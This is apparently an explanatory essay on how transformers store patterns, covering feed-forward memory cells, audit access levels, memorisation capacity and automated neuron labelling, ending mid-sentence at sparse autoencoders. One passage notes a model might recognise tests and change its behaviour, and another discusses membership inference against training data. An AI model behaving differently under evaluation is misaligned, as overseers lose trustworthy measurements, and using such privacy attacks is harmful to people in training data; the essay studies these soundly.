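# Why understanding transformer internals matters for interpretability, data security and model development

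## The claim and the parts of a transformer it concerns

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models, which write text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. Anyone can look up the operations a transformer performs, but it is much harder to find out what a particular model has learned to do with them, and researchers disagree about how much the effort is worth. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that understanding how and why transformers work is crucial to many aspects of language technology, including "model interpretability, data security, and development of better models".

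For interpretability, the effort to say what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, they thought later studies might automate work they had given to graduate students, who read the texts that activated a component of the model and worked out what those texts had in common. For data security, they pointed to membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. The components they had studied might make this easier for someone who can read the model's internals. For model development, they suggested studying cases where a component picks up the right pattern but the rest of the model suppresses it before the output, since such cases might guide new designs.

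The paper makes all three predictions tentatively and tests none of them. The data security prediction describes an attack in which someone establishes that a document, such as a clinic's letter, was in the training data, and so learns something about the patient. Understanding the model better therefore helps attackers as well as engineers who want to measure how much the model leaks.

### One prompt through the network

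*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses a short example to show what each part does. Given "A report about the Impressionists", a model continues with "has" and not "have". The verb has to agree with "report", even though the nearest noun is plural.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be several. This example treats each of the five words as one token. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, which is a list of *d* numbers. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, *d* is 1,024, so the prompt becomes five vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

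Each of the five vectors is the start of a residual stream, a running vector for its token to which every layer adds something. A layer has two parts, attention and feed-forward, and the arithmetic for one token is short:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of the earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from every token up to and including the current one. It multiplies the query with each key, divides by a constant, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then computes a third vector, the "value", from each of these tokens, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. At the position of "Impressionists", a head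 that puts most of its weight on "report" brings over the information that the subject is singular. Only a study of a given model can show whether it does this with one head or several.

The feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. With small correction terms left out, its output is

FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ) vₘ

where *f* is a simple function that, in the original design, turns negative numbers into zero. Geva and colleagues read this formula as a memory made of *m* cells. Each cell has a key *k*, which detects a pattern in the text so far, and a value *v*, which the cell adds to the stream in proportion to how well the key matches. Their illustration is a cell whose key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and whose value favours "while" as the next word. These keys and values share only their names with those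 of attention. Training fixes the keys and values of a memory cell once and for all, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values afresh for every text.

The feed-forward part of the network was chosen for study because of its size. It uses 8*d*² weights per layer, while attention uses 4*d*². For *d* = 1,024, that is about 8.4 million weights against 4.2 million. The feed-forward part therefore holds two-thirds of the weights in the layers, but most earlier studies had passed over it in favour of attention.

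After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by another large matrix, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, ideally "has", appends it to the prompt, and repeats the process for the next token.

Every component adds to the same vector, which makes the design unusually easy to analyze. As Ferrando and colleagues show, the final score for "has" can be split into contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward layer and the original embedding. This sum includes only direct contributions, so it misses the effect a head in an early layer has by changing what a later layer receives, which can be large.

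Current models keep this outline but vary the parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain how models compute their behaviour, describes one widespread change, the mixture of experts. This design replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, from 8 to 256 or more, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This complicates the 2020 account, because the memory cells that can act on a token now depend on the router's choice.

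### Weights, activations and who can see them

A transformer's numbers are either weights or activations. The weights are the embedding table, the matrices inside the attention heads, and the keys and values of the memory cells. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text the model receives. The activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, including the queries, the attention proportions, the strength of the match between the text and each key, and the residual stream. The 2020 model has 247 million weights. Its 16 layers have 4,096 memory cells each, so it also computes 65,536 match strengths for every token, and these change with the text.

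For data security, the difference between weights and activations determines whose data is at risk. Whatever a model retains of its training texts must be in the weights, while activations carry traces of what a user has just typed.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) defines the kinds of access that people can have to these numbers. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in each number would change the output) and train the model further. Some kinds of access fall in between, such as when a provider also returns the probability of each next token. The paper also describes an arrangement in which an auditor may run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

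Training data, source code and documentation fall outside this scale, in what they call outside-the-box access. Someone can therefore have all of a model's weights and still not know which texts it was trained on, so membership inference remains an open question even for people with white-box access.

A model's developer has full access to it, including the training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights have been published by its developer, has white-box access to it, but usually not to its training data. Customers who use a model through an API, a connection through which programs send prompts and receive answers, have black-box or limited grey-box access. Outside auditors have had access closer to a customer's than to a developer's. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary external audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone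 beyond black-box access and some documentation.

Regulators in the European Union can now ask for much more. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows such a request to cover the weights, the means to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Act allows an evaluation only to determine whether the provider complies, when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can therefore request access in particular cases, with fines for noncompliance, but it does not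 have standing access to every model.

### Why the developer does not already know

The people who build a model still need to investigate it because, as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A developer chooses the layout of the network, the training texts and the goal, which is to predict the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights in a very long series of small steps, each of which makes the training texts a little more probable. These steps can produce a memory cell for periods of time that end in "a" without anyone having written one.

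In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so anyone who reads the source code is reading the rules. A transformer's source code is mostly instructions for multiplying matrices. It is the same whether the model has learned French or chess notation, so someone who has the code but not the weights can learn little about the model from it.

A model's outputs do not show how it computes them either. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers on a test through very different computations. One may use a rule that holds generally, and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

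### Four premises

So there is a gap in the developer's knowledge. That closing it is *crucial* to audits, data protection and design is a further claim, and by 2026 even people close to the original paper treated a version of it as open. Mor Geva was a senior advisor to the survey by Barez and colleagues, which calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms leads to safer systems "largely untested". Laid out step by step, the case for the 2020 claim needs four premises:

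1. People can describe the internal structure of a transformer accurately.
2. The description shows things that the model's behaviour does not.
3. Knowing those things changes what an auditor, a data-protection engineer or a designer does.
4. The result is better than what methods that never look inside achieve.

Each of them can fail while the others hold.

Explanations of neural networks are hard to get right because they can be true and pass a test but still mislead by leaving something out. Barez and colleagues describe an example involving networks trained on group operations, a narrow mathematical task. Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 how such networks solve it. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both fell short. Since careful work on such a limited task needed two revisions,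 a confident explanation of a full-sized language model deserves some suspicion.

A description of a model's internals can also be right and add nothing new, because many questions about a model can be answered by testing its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI audits, argues for black-box testing on the grounds that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The argument weakens if a model can tell a test from ordinary use and adjusts its behaviour, a problem that Barez and colleagues take seriously. Black-box tests can also prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since the testers may not have found the right prompt.

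A correct finding about where a model stores a fact may still not change what engineers do. Barez and colleagues warn that identifying a mechanism, and even confirming by experiment that it causes a behaviour, does not guarantee that an engineer can reliably control that behaviour. One reason is that other parts of the network can compensate for the part that the engineer changed.

Finally, methods that examine a model's internals should be compared with simpler ones, because even an accurate and useful finding may have been available with less work. A mechanic might strip down an engine to discover that no fuel is reaching it, when the dashboard gauge already showed this. According to Barez and colleagues, plain instructions in the prompt often control a model better than interventions on its activations do, and the internal methods can require a lot of computation. One tool for tracing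 a model's computations can take thousands of hours of processor time to train for a model of nine billion weights, which is small by current standards.

People with a stake in the answer have argued for both black-box and white-box access. When Google lobbied the EU over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as input and output audits. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They list techniques that need white-box access, including gradient-guided attacks and further training to bring out dormant abilities, and add that black-box results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a narrower position than Google's, treating black-box access as the minimum for any audit and cautioning that overly broad access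 can expose a company's secrets or help attackers. White-box access allows more techniques, which counts in its favour, but that does not show that auditors who use them find more.

Whether knowing the internals is "crucial" depends most on this comparison. If an outsider with a good set of prompts does as well, that knowledge is useful at best. Each of the three areas has a different method that works without studying the internals. In interpretability, an auditor can question the model. In data security, an engineer can test the model's outputs for leaked data or remove sensitive texts before training. In model development, a designer can train several variants and keep the one that scores best without knowing why it did better.

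## How a transformer stores patterns, and how much it can hold

An auditor who opens up a model and an engineer who wants to protect its training data both need to know how weights can hold anything at all. For the feed-forward layers, Geva and colleagues proposed an answer that starts from the layer's formula. Write the *m* keys of a layer as the rows of a matrix K and the *m* values as the rows of a matrix V, and the sum over memory cells becomes

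FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The small ᵀ means that K's rows and columns are swapped, so that x · Kᵀ gives all *m* match strengths at once. The function *f* then sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplying the result by V gives the weighted sum of the values.

The formula for a feed-forward layer is almost the same as the one for a "neural memory", a component that Sukhbaatar and colleagues designed in 2015 to store pairs of keys and values explicitly. In a neural memory, a softmax makes the match strengths add up to one, so a higher strength for one cell leaves less for the others. A feed-forward layer has no such limit, so any number of its cells can respond strongly to the same text.

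### Three cells by hand

A layer with three cells and vectors of two numbers is small enough to work out on paper. Suppose the text so far is "They stayed for a", and the residual stream at "a" is x = (2, 1). The vocabulary has three words, with the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "week", (0, 1) for "year" and (0.8, 0.8) for "while". All the numbers are invented, and the example leaves out a rescaling step that real models apply to x first.

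| Cell | Key | Match x · k | After *f* | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The layer's output is the sum of the last column, (2, 2). A vector's score for a word is its dot product with that word's unembedding vector, and the vector favours the word with the highest score. The value of cell 1 scores 1 for "week", 0 for "year" and 0.8 for "while", so it favours "week". Cell 3 favours "year". Cell 2 has the largest value and strongly favours "week", but it adds nothing because its key does not match. The combined output scores 2 for "week", 2 for "year" and 3.2 for "while", so the layer favours "while", even though none of its cells do.

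The model then adds this output to the residual stream, which changes from (2, 1) to (4, 3). The top prediction is "while" both before and after the layer, but its softmax probability rises from 52% to 78%.

### What the cells of a real model contain

A layer can have the formula of a memory even if nobody can make sense of what it has learned. Geva and colleagues therefore examined the weights of their 16-layer model, which was trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

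They began with the keys of 160 of the 65,536 cells, drawing 10 at random from each layer. They computed how strongly each key matched every opening stretch of every sentence in the training data. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has three such stretches, "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, a graduate student then read the 25 stretches with the strongest match and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students called a pattern shallow if the stretches shared a word or phrase, and semantic if they shared a topic.

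The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted one of the patterns. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", whether the word referred to footballers or to military equipment. Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards, and one key in the last layer responded to texts about television shows that had no particular word in common. A key could mix the two kinds. Most of the texts for one key in layer 5 ended in "press", which could mean pressing a button or a press conference, but another was about news and did not contain the word.

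Only one student read the texts for each key, so the study does not show whether a second reader would have found the same patterns. The 25 texts came from a pool of more than 100 million, so the labels describe what a cell responds to most strongly and may miss much of what it responds to less strongly.

In a second test, which did not rely on human judgement, Geva and colleagues took the 50 texts that most strongly matched each of 1,600 keys and deleted the first word, the last word or a random one. Deleting the last word changed the match more than deleting the first. Deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if the cells there respond to the topic rather than the final word.

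The results for the values were less clear. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as in the toy example, and checked whether its top word was the word that came next in the text that best matched the cell's key. In layers 1 to 10, the two words were almost never the same. From layer 11, the rate of agreement rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word picked at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000.

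That is almost 9,000 times the rate expected by chance, but over 96% of the cells failed the test even in the best layer. The test is strict because it compares a single word with a single text. Geva and colleagues also examined the 100 values that favoured their top word most heavily, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these values, the top word matched the next word in at least one of the cell's 50 strongest texts. One cell predicted "part" and was right for 92% of its texts, including one that ended "owing in large", while another predicted "jail" and was right for 4%.

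The poor result in the lower layers may come from the conversion, which assumes that every layer represents words the same way the output does. If the lower layers represent words differently, their values could hold useful information that this method fails to recover. On this evidence, keys act as pattern detectors throughout the model, while values act as next-word predictions in some cells in the upper third.

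### Many cells for each prediction

A layer usually combines many cells to produce its output, so finding a fact or phrase in a model is not as simple as looking it up in a card index. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 texts from outside the training data through the model, and a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 cells. In every layer, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual cell in at least about 68% of cases. This can happen when cells' outputs combine, as "week" and "year" combined into "while" in the toy layer.

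The remaining cases, in which at least one cell predicted the same word as its layer, tended to be simple. In 60% of them the word was a very common one such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the text was shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single cells may store the predictions for very common patterns, and that all other patterns need a combination of cells.

The model also combines results across layers. For about a third of the texts, the model's final word already ranked first in the residual stream in the bottom few layers, and this share rose quickly from layer 10. A feed-forward layer usually left the top word unchanged, even when its own output ranked a different word first. When the top word did change, it rarely became the layer's own top word. More often a third word replaced it, possibly because the layer had suppressed the leading word.

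A model therefore probably spreads what it has learned about a given text over many cells, and each cell responds to many texts. If a typical text activates 10% to 50% of the cells, then the average cell responds to 10% to 50% of texts. An engineer who switches off a cell to remove one phrase will also disturb how the model handles many other texts, which makes it harder to trace a fact to one place by intervening on the model.

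There is also a geometrical reason why stored items get in one another's way. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, treat the feed-forward layer as a long-term memory and attention as a short-term one, and ask how cleanly each can return a stored item. Suppose that x is exactly the key of cell 1. The output is

f(k₁ · k₁) v₁ + f(k₁ · k₂) v₂ + f(k₁ · k₃) v₃ + …

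The first term is the wanted value, and the others are noise. The noise is certain to vanish only if the other keys are at right angles to k₁ or point away from it, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. Zhong and colleagues calculate that for *N* random keys, the noise is about *N*/2*d* times as strong as the signal, measured by squared length. With the 4,096 cells and 1,024 dimensions of the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the noise would be twice as strong as the signal. Trained keys are not random, and a layer that blends its cells may not need to return any of them cleanly, but the calculation shows why a feed-forward layer cannot keep thousands of items strictly apart. Attention does much better on the same measure because its exponential function magnifies the difference between a close match and a poor one.

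### Moving the memories from one model to another

Geva and colleagues observed a trained model without changing its weights, so they could show that cells are correlated with patterns but not that the model depends on those cells to remember. A more direct test is to move the feed-forward weights and see whether the memories move with them. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) did this in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, using small transformers trained on 100,000 sequences of 100 random zeros and ones. Because the bits are random, a model can predict the next one better than chance only if it has stored the sequence.

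For the swap, they used models with a single attention layer followed by a somewhat deeper feed-forward block than usual. They trained a model for 40,000 steps on one set of sequences, saved a copy, and trained it for another 40,000 steps on a completely new set. It then predicted the new sequences well but could no longer predict the old ones. They combined the new attention weights with the old feed-forward weights in a hybrid model. Without further training, the hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance.

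The old feed-forward weights must therefore have held information about particular sequences, which attention could still use after being retrained on other data. But the recovery was partial. Nguyen and colleagues claim only "above-chance" accuracy, so the old attention weights may have held part of the memory, or the new ones may have passed it on in a slightly different form. The model also had only one attention layer, while commercial models have dozens, so the result may not apply to them.

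A transformer can also store facts outside its feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and removed all the feed-forward layers from some of them. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models without these layers stored as much per weight as the others, though less in total because they had fewer weights. When each fact appeared only 100 times, removing the layers cut the amount stored per weight by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can evidently store the facts instead, but they need more repetition. An engineer who searches only the feed-forward layers for a sensitive text may therefore miss some of it.

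### Why models get faster at memorising

Larger models hold more, as expected. They also memorise a text after fewer repetitions in training, which is harder to explain because training changes the weights in small steps whatever the model's size. Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect with random bits, so better language modelling cannot explain it.

Their explanation is that models learn how to memorise, which they call meta-memorisation. The change of dataset provides the clearest evidence. At the moment of the switch, accuracy fell to chance, because nothing the model had stored was of any use for the new sequences. It then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. (A sequence counted as memorised when the model predicted at least 90% of its bits.)

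Nguyen and colleagues could also work out how quickly the effect grows. They made some sequences common and others rare, so that the one with rank *k* turned up in proportion to 1/*k*. The rarer sequences needed fewer presentations, in proportion to 1/*k*^α, with α at about 0.7 in models of 12 layers and 0.85 in models of one. Such a sequence crosses the threshold at a training step proportional to its number of presentations times *k*, which is *k*^(1−α). By that point its share, 1/*k*, of everything the model has stored must come to 100 bits, so the total must have grown in proportion to *k*. It follows that the rate of storage rises with training time *t* as *t*^β, where

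β = α / (1 − α)

This gives a β of about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. When β is 2.3, a model that has trained twice as long stores about five times as much at each step. The growth eventually stops, but later in larger models.

The skill appears to come from the attention heads. In one trained model, Nguyen and colleagues saw that each head attended to certain positions in the sequence, whatever came after them. The result is a vector that identifies the sequence. A simple classifier was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading when it used the attention output, but less than 50% accurate when it used the output of the feed-forward block. The heads can already produce identifiers for new sequences, so the feed-forward weights only have to learn which bits belong to which identifier. When the researchers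 set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences.

A simpler explanation for the advantage of larger models is that the same data fills less of their capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on random labels. Memorising the labels took about 12 × e^(11.1*f*) passes through the data, where *f* is the fraction of the model's capacity they filled, for fractions from about 2% to 51%. A dataset that fills 40% of a model's capacity takes about 1,000 passes. In a model twice the size, it fills 20% and takes about 110.

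That explains why a larger model is faster, but not why the same model speeds up on a second dataset of the same size, which takes up the same fraction of the model's capacity as the first. Both explanations may be correct. If either applies to language, a large model late in training could retain a private letter that appeared only once in the data. The experiments make this plausible but don't establish it, because they used random symbols and very small models.

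### Measuring capacity in bits per parameter

A bit is the amount of information in one fair coin toss. A token drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. A model's capacity is the most information about its training data that it can hold, and researchers divide this by the number of parameters to get bits per parameter. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits.

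Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by using the model to compress text. If a model assigns a text probability *p*, a suitable code can encode the text in −log₂ *p* bits. A string of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits without a model. If a trained model assigns the string a probability of one half, it takes one bit, so the model must have stored the other 703. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over whole datasets, and used larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

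The amount of data stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. The researchers call this a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to use the weights. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of about 2 bits per weight. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and a few other details, which came to 47.6 bits excluding the name. The researchers counted only the facts, not the wording. They also checked that the models could answer questions about these people after some further training, so their figure measures knowledge that a model can use and not just text that it can recite. In models of 1 million to 500 million weights,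 capacity peaked at 2 bits per weight or slightly more when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per weight.

Nguyen and colleagues put the figure at 0.5 to 1 bit. They counted 100 bits for each sequence that passed the 90% mark and nothing for the rest, no matter how much of them the model had stored. The rule can also overcount, because a sequence with 10% of its bits wrong contains only about 53 bits of correct information. They did not tune the learning rate for each model, and the models were still improving slowly when training ended.

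The three results differ by a factor of up to seven, but they are compatible because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every partial saving on data with no other content to learn. The models of Allen-Zhu and Li also had to learn English sentences, while those of Nguyen and colleagues were trained less carefully and held to an all-or-nothing threshold.

A more serious disagreement is whether capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights at all. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers trained for too short a time and tuned too few settings. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts without error. Each fact looked like "Paris, capital of, France", and the sets ranged from 45 to 49,920 facts. With up to 40,000 repetitions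 and a thorough search for good settings, the vector length the model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For the largest set, the model had just 4,617 attention and feed-forward weights in total. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier researchers had done, the number of weights had to grow faster than the number of facts.

Those 4,617 weights leave out the embedding table, which had a separate row for every person or place and made up 99% of the model. When Basareh and colleagues included the table, capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets and appeared to be levelling off. In another experiment they kept the number of facts at 9,216 and cut the vocabulary from 9,217 items to 192. The vectors then had to be 45 numbers long instead of 6, and capacity was about 1.8 bits per parameter for the whole model.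 The rest of the network evidently has to make up for a smaller table. Their result therefore changes our understanding of where the facts can be stored, but the total capacity is still a few bits per parameter.

| Source | What the model memorised | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Strings of random tokens | Every bit saved by compression | About 3.6 |
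| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | Sets learned without error | 2.04–2.19 for larger sets |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Facts, but not wording | About 2 after 1,000 appearances, 1 after 100 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Every bit saved by compression | About 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random zeros and ones | Sequences at 90% accuracy | 0.5–1 |

Ordinary training data is much less favourable than any of these. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold if each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if each appeared 1,000 times. Starting each useful text with a special token, much as a web page comes with its domain name, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold.

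All these models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence for full-sized ones is indirect. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used for each token. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity, although it used 8.8% of its weights at a time.

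Li's results are too rough to give a model's capacity in bits. An estimate of a model's size from its score can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. Li also dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, so the choice of questions creates some of the link between size and score. Still, the results show no sign that large models stop gaining factual knowledge as they grow.

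### What 8 billion weights could hold

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion weights holds

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. To compare the two, one has to decide how much information a token of text carries for a model that already knows the language. Assume 3 bits. The training data then comes to 45 trillion bits, about 1,600 times what the model can hold, so the model cannot possibly contain all of it word for word.

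The same capacity looks much larger when measured in books. At the assumed 3 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes up 300,000 bits, so 28.8 billion bits would hold 96,000 books.

This figure depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested together. The 3 bits per token are a guess, and at 6 bits the number of books would halve. The calculation also assumes that the model uses all its capacity for books and none for grammar, arithmetic or anything else, and that the training text is repeated enough to fill that capacity. Most importantly, it extrapolates from the capacity measurements of Morris and colleagues, which stop at models with 20 million weights, 400 times smaller than the model in the example. They also trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, their largest, but used it to check a related prediction. With Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, the estimate is about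 53,000 books, and with 0.5 bits, the bottom of the range, it is about 13,000.

Morris and colleagues also repeated their measurements on web text with all duplicates removed. The small models they trained memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. As the datasets grew beyond that capacity, the models stored less about any particular passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share.

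Real training data contains duplicates, however, and a model uses more of its capacity on some texts than on others. An equal division would give each of the 15 trillion tokens about 0.002 bits. But a novel that appears in the data hundreds of times can take up its full 300,000 bits and still use only a hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity. The average is therefore of very little use for judging whether a model contains a particular book or letter, and people have to try extracting the text to find out.

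## Describing what each part of a model responds to

Labelling every memory cell in the 2020 model would have taken about 400 times as much reading as the graduate students did for Geva and colleagues. Later researchers automated the work within three years, as had been predicted they might, though the early results were poor.

Most researchers who have worked on this problem call a memory cell a neuron and say that it fires when the text matches its key. Many current models multiply two matches to get a neuron's activation, so the activation can also be negative. When it is, the neuron subtracts its value from the residual stream. Researchers describe the positive and negative sides, or poles, separately.

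### Writing a description and scoring it

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the usual procedure for describing what a neuron responds to. Software runs a large body of text through the model and saves the passages in which the neuron fires most strongly. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share. A language model then uses only this description to estimate, token by token, how strongly the neuron will fire on other passages. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if the description doesn't help.

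The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Only 1.7% of the descriptions scored above 0.7, the level at which a description accounts for about half the variation in a neuron's activation. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls this the team's most generous measure. Half of the test passages were ones in which the neuron fired unusually strongly. On randomly chosen passages, 0.2% of the descriptions scored above 0.7.

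The best recent results come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a paper from the AI startup Goodfire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The agents could run experiments on a neuron as well as read the passages that made it fire most strongly. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions, a model could also write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were wrong.

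The researchers' most demanding test measured whether a description could replace the neuron. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, replacing the missing activations with ones estimated from the description reversed 73% of the repairable damage.

The 95% figure overstates how well the judge would do on ordinary text, which seldom contains what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Given a thousand ordinary passages, it would probably flag the right one along with about 50 others. Even so, automated labelling has improved from failing on nearly every neuron to producing descriptions that predict a good deal about when a neuron fires.

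### What a good description can leave out

Automated descriptions have the same weakness as the students' labels because both come from the strongest examples. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on stories about other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. An auditor who knew it as "the *Titanic* neuron" would be puzzled to see it fire on a text about a locomotive. His team's tool also used only the words before each activation, so it sometimes described an unrelated function when the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

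The label may also describe what makes a neuron fire but leave out what the neuron then does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. One neuron in layer 28 pushes the model towards the word "John", whether the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Someone who read only that description would see a strange mixture of computer security and scripture, and would not learn that the neuron has the same effect in both cases.

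A description that predicts every activation of a neuron does not prove that the neuron affects the model's output, since later layers might ignore it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of causal tests, such as switching a component off, among common mistakes. It also warns of "interpretability illusions", explanations that look plausible on the first set of texts but fail on a broader one.

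### Three features in two dimensions

The early failures may also have occurred because many neurons had no single meaning to describe. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic (2022) had reported that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models.

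The leading explanation was superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Suppose that a model has only two numbers with which to represent three features, A, B and C. It can assign them three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the model takes the dot product of the vector and that feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero. If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0). The dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so the model reads A at full strength and nothing else. If A and B are both present, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the model reads each at only half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, leaving (0, 0).

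Packing features in this way works well when they are rare. If three features are each present 1% of the time, independently, then two or more coincide in only about 1% of the cases where any is present, compared with 57% if each is present half the time. Most topics and names are absent from most texts, so a language model could gain a lot from such packing.

Representing three features with two numbers makes single neurons hard to interpret. If the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, the first neuron changes with all three features and the second with both B and C. A list of the texts that activate either neuron will look incoherent, even though each feature has a distinct direction.

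A neuron can look polysemantic without any superposition. A reader of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagined a neuron whose activation rises when a system gets warmer or when two gases mix. The neuron measures entropy, which increases in both cases, but an observer who doesn't know physics might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

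### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, a researcher can try to recover the hidden directions and describe those instead of the neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It works as follows:

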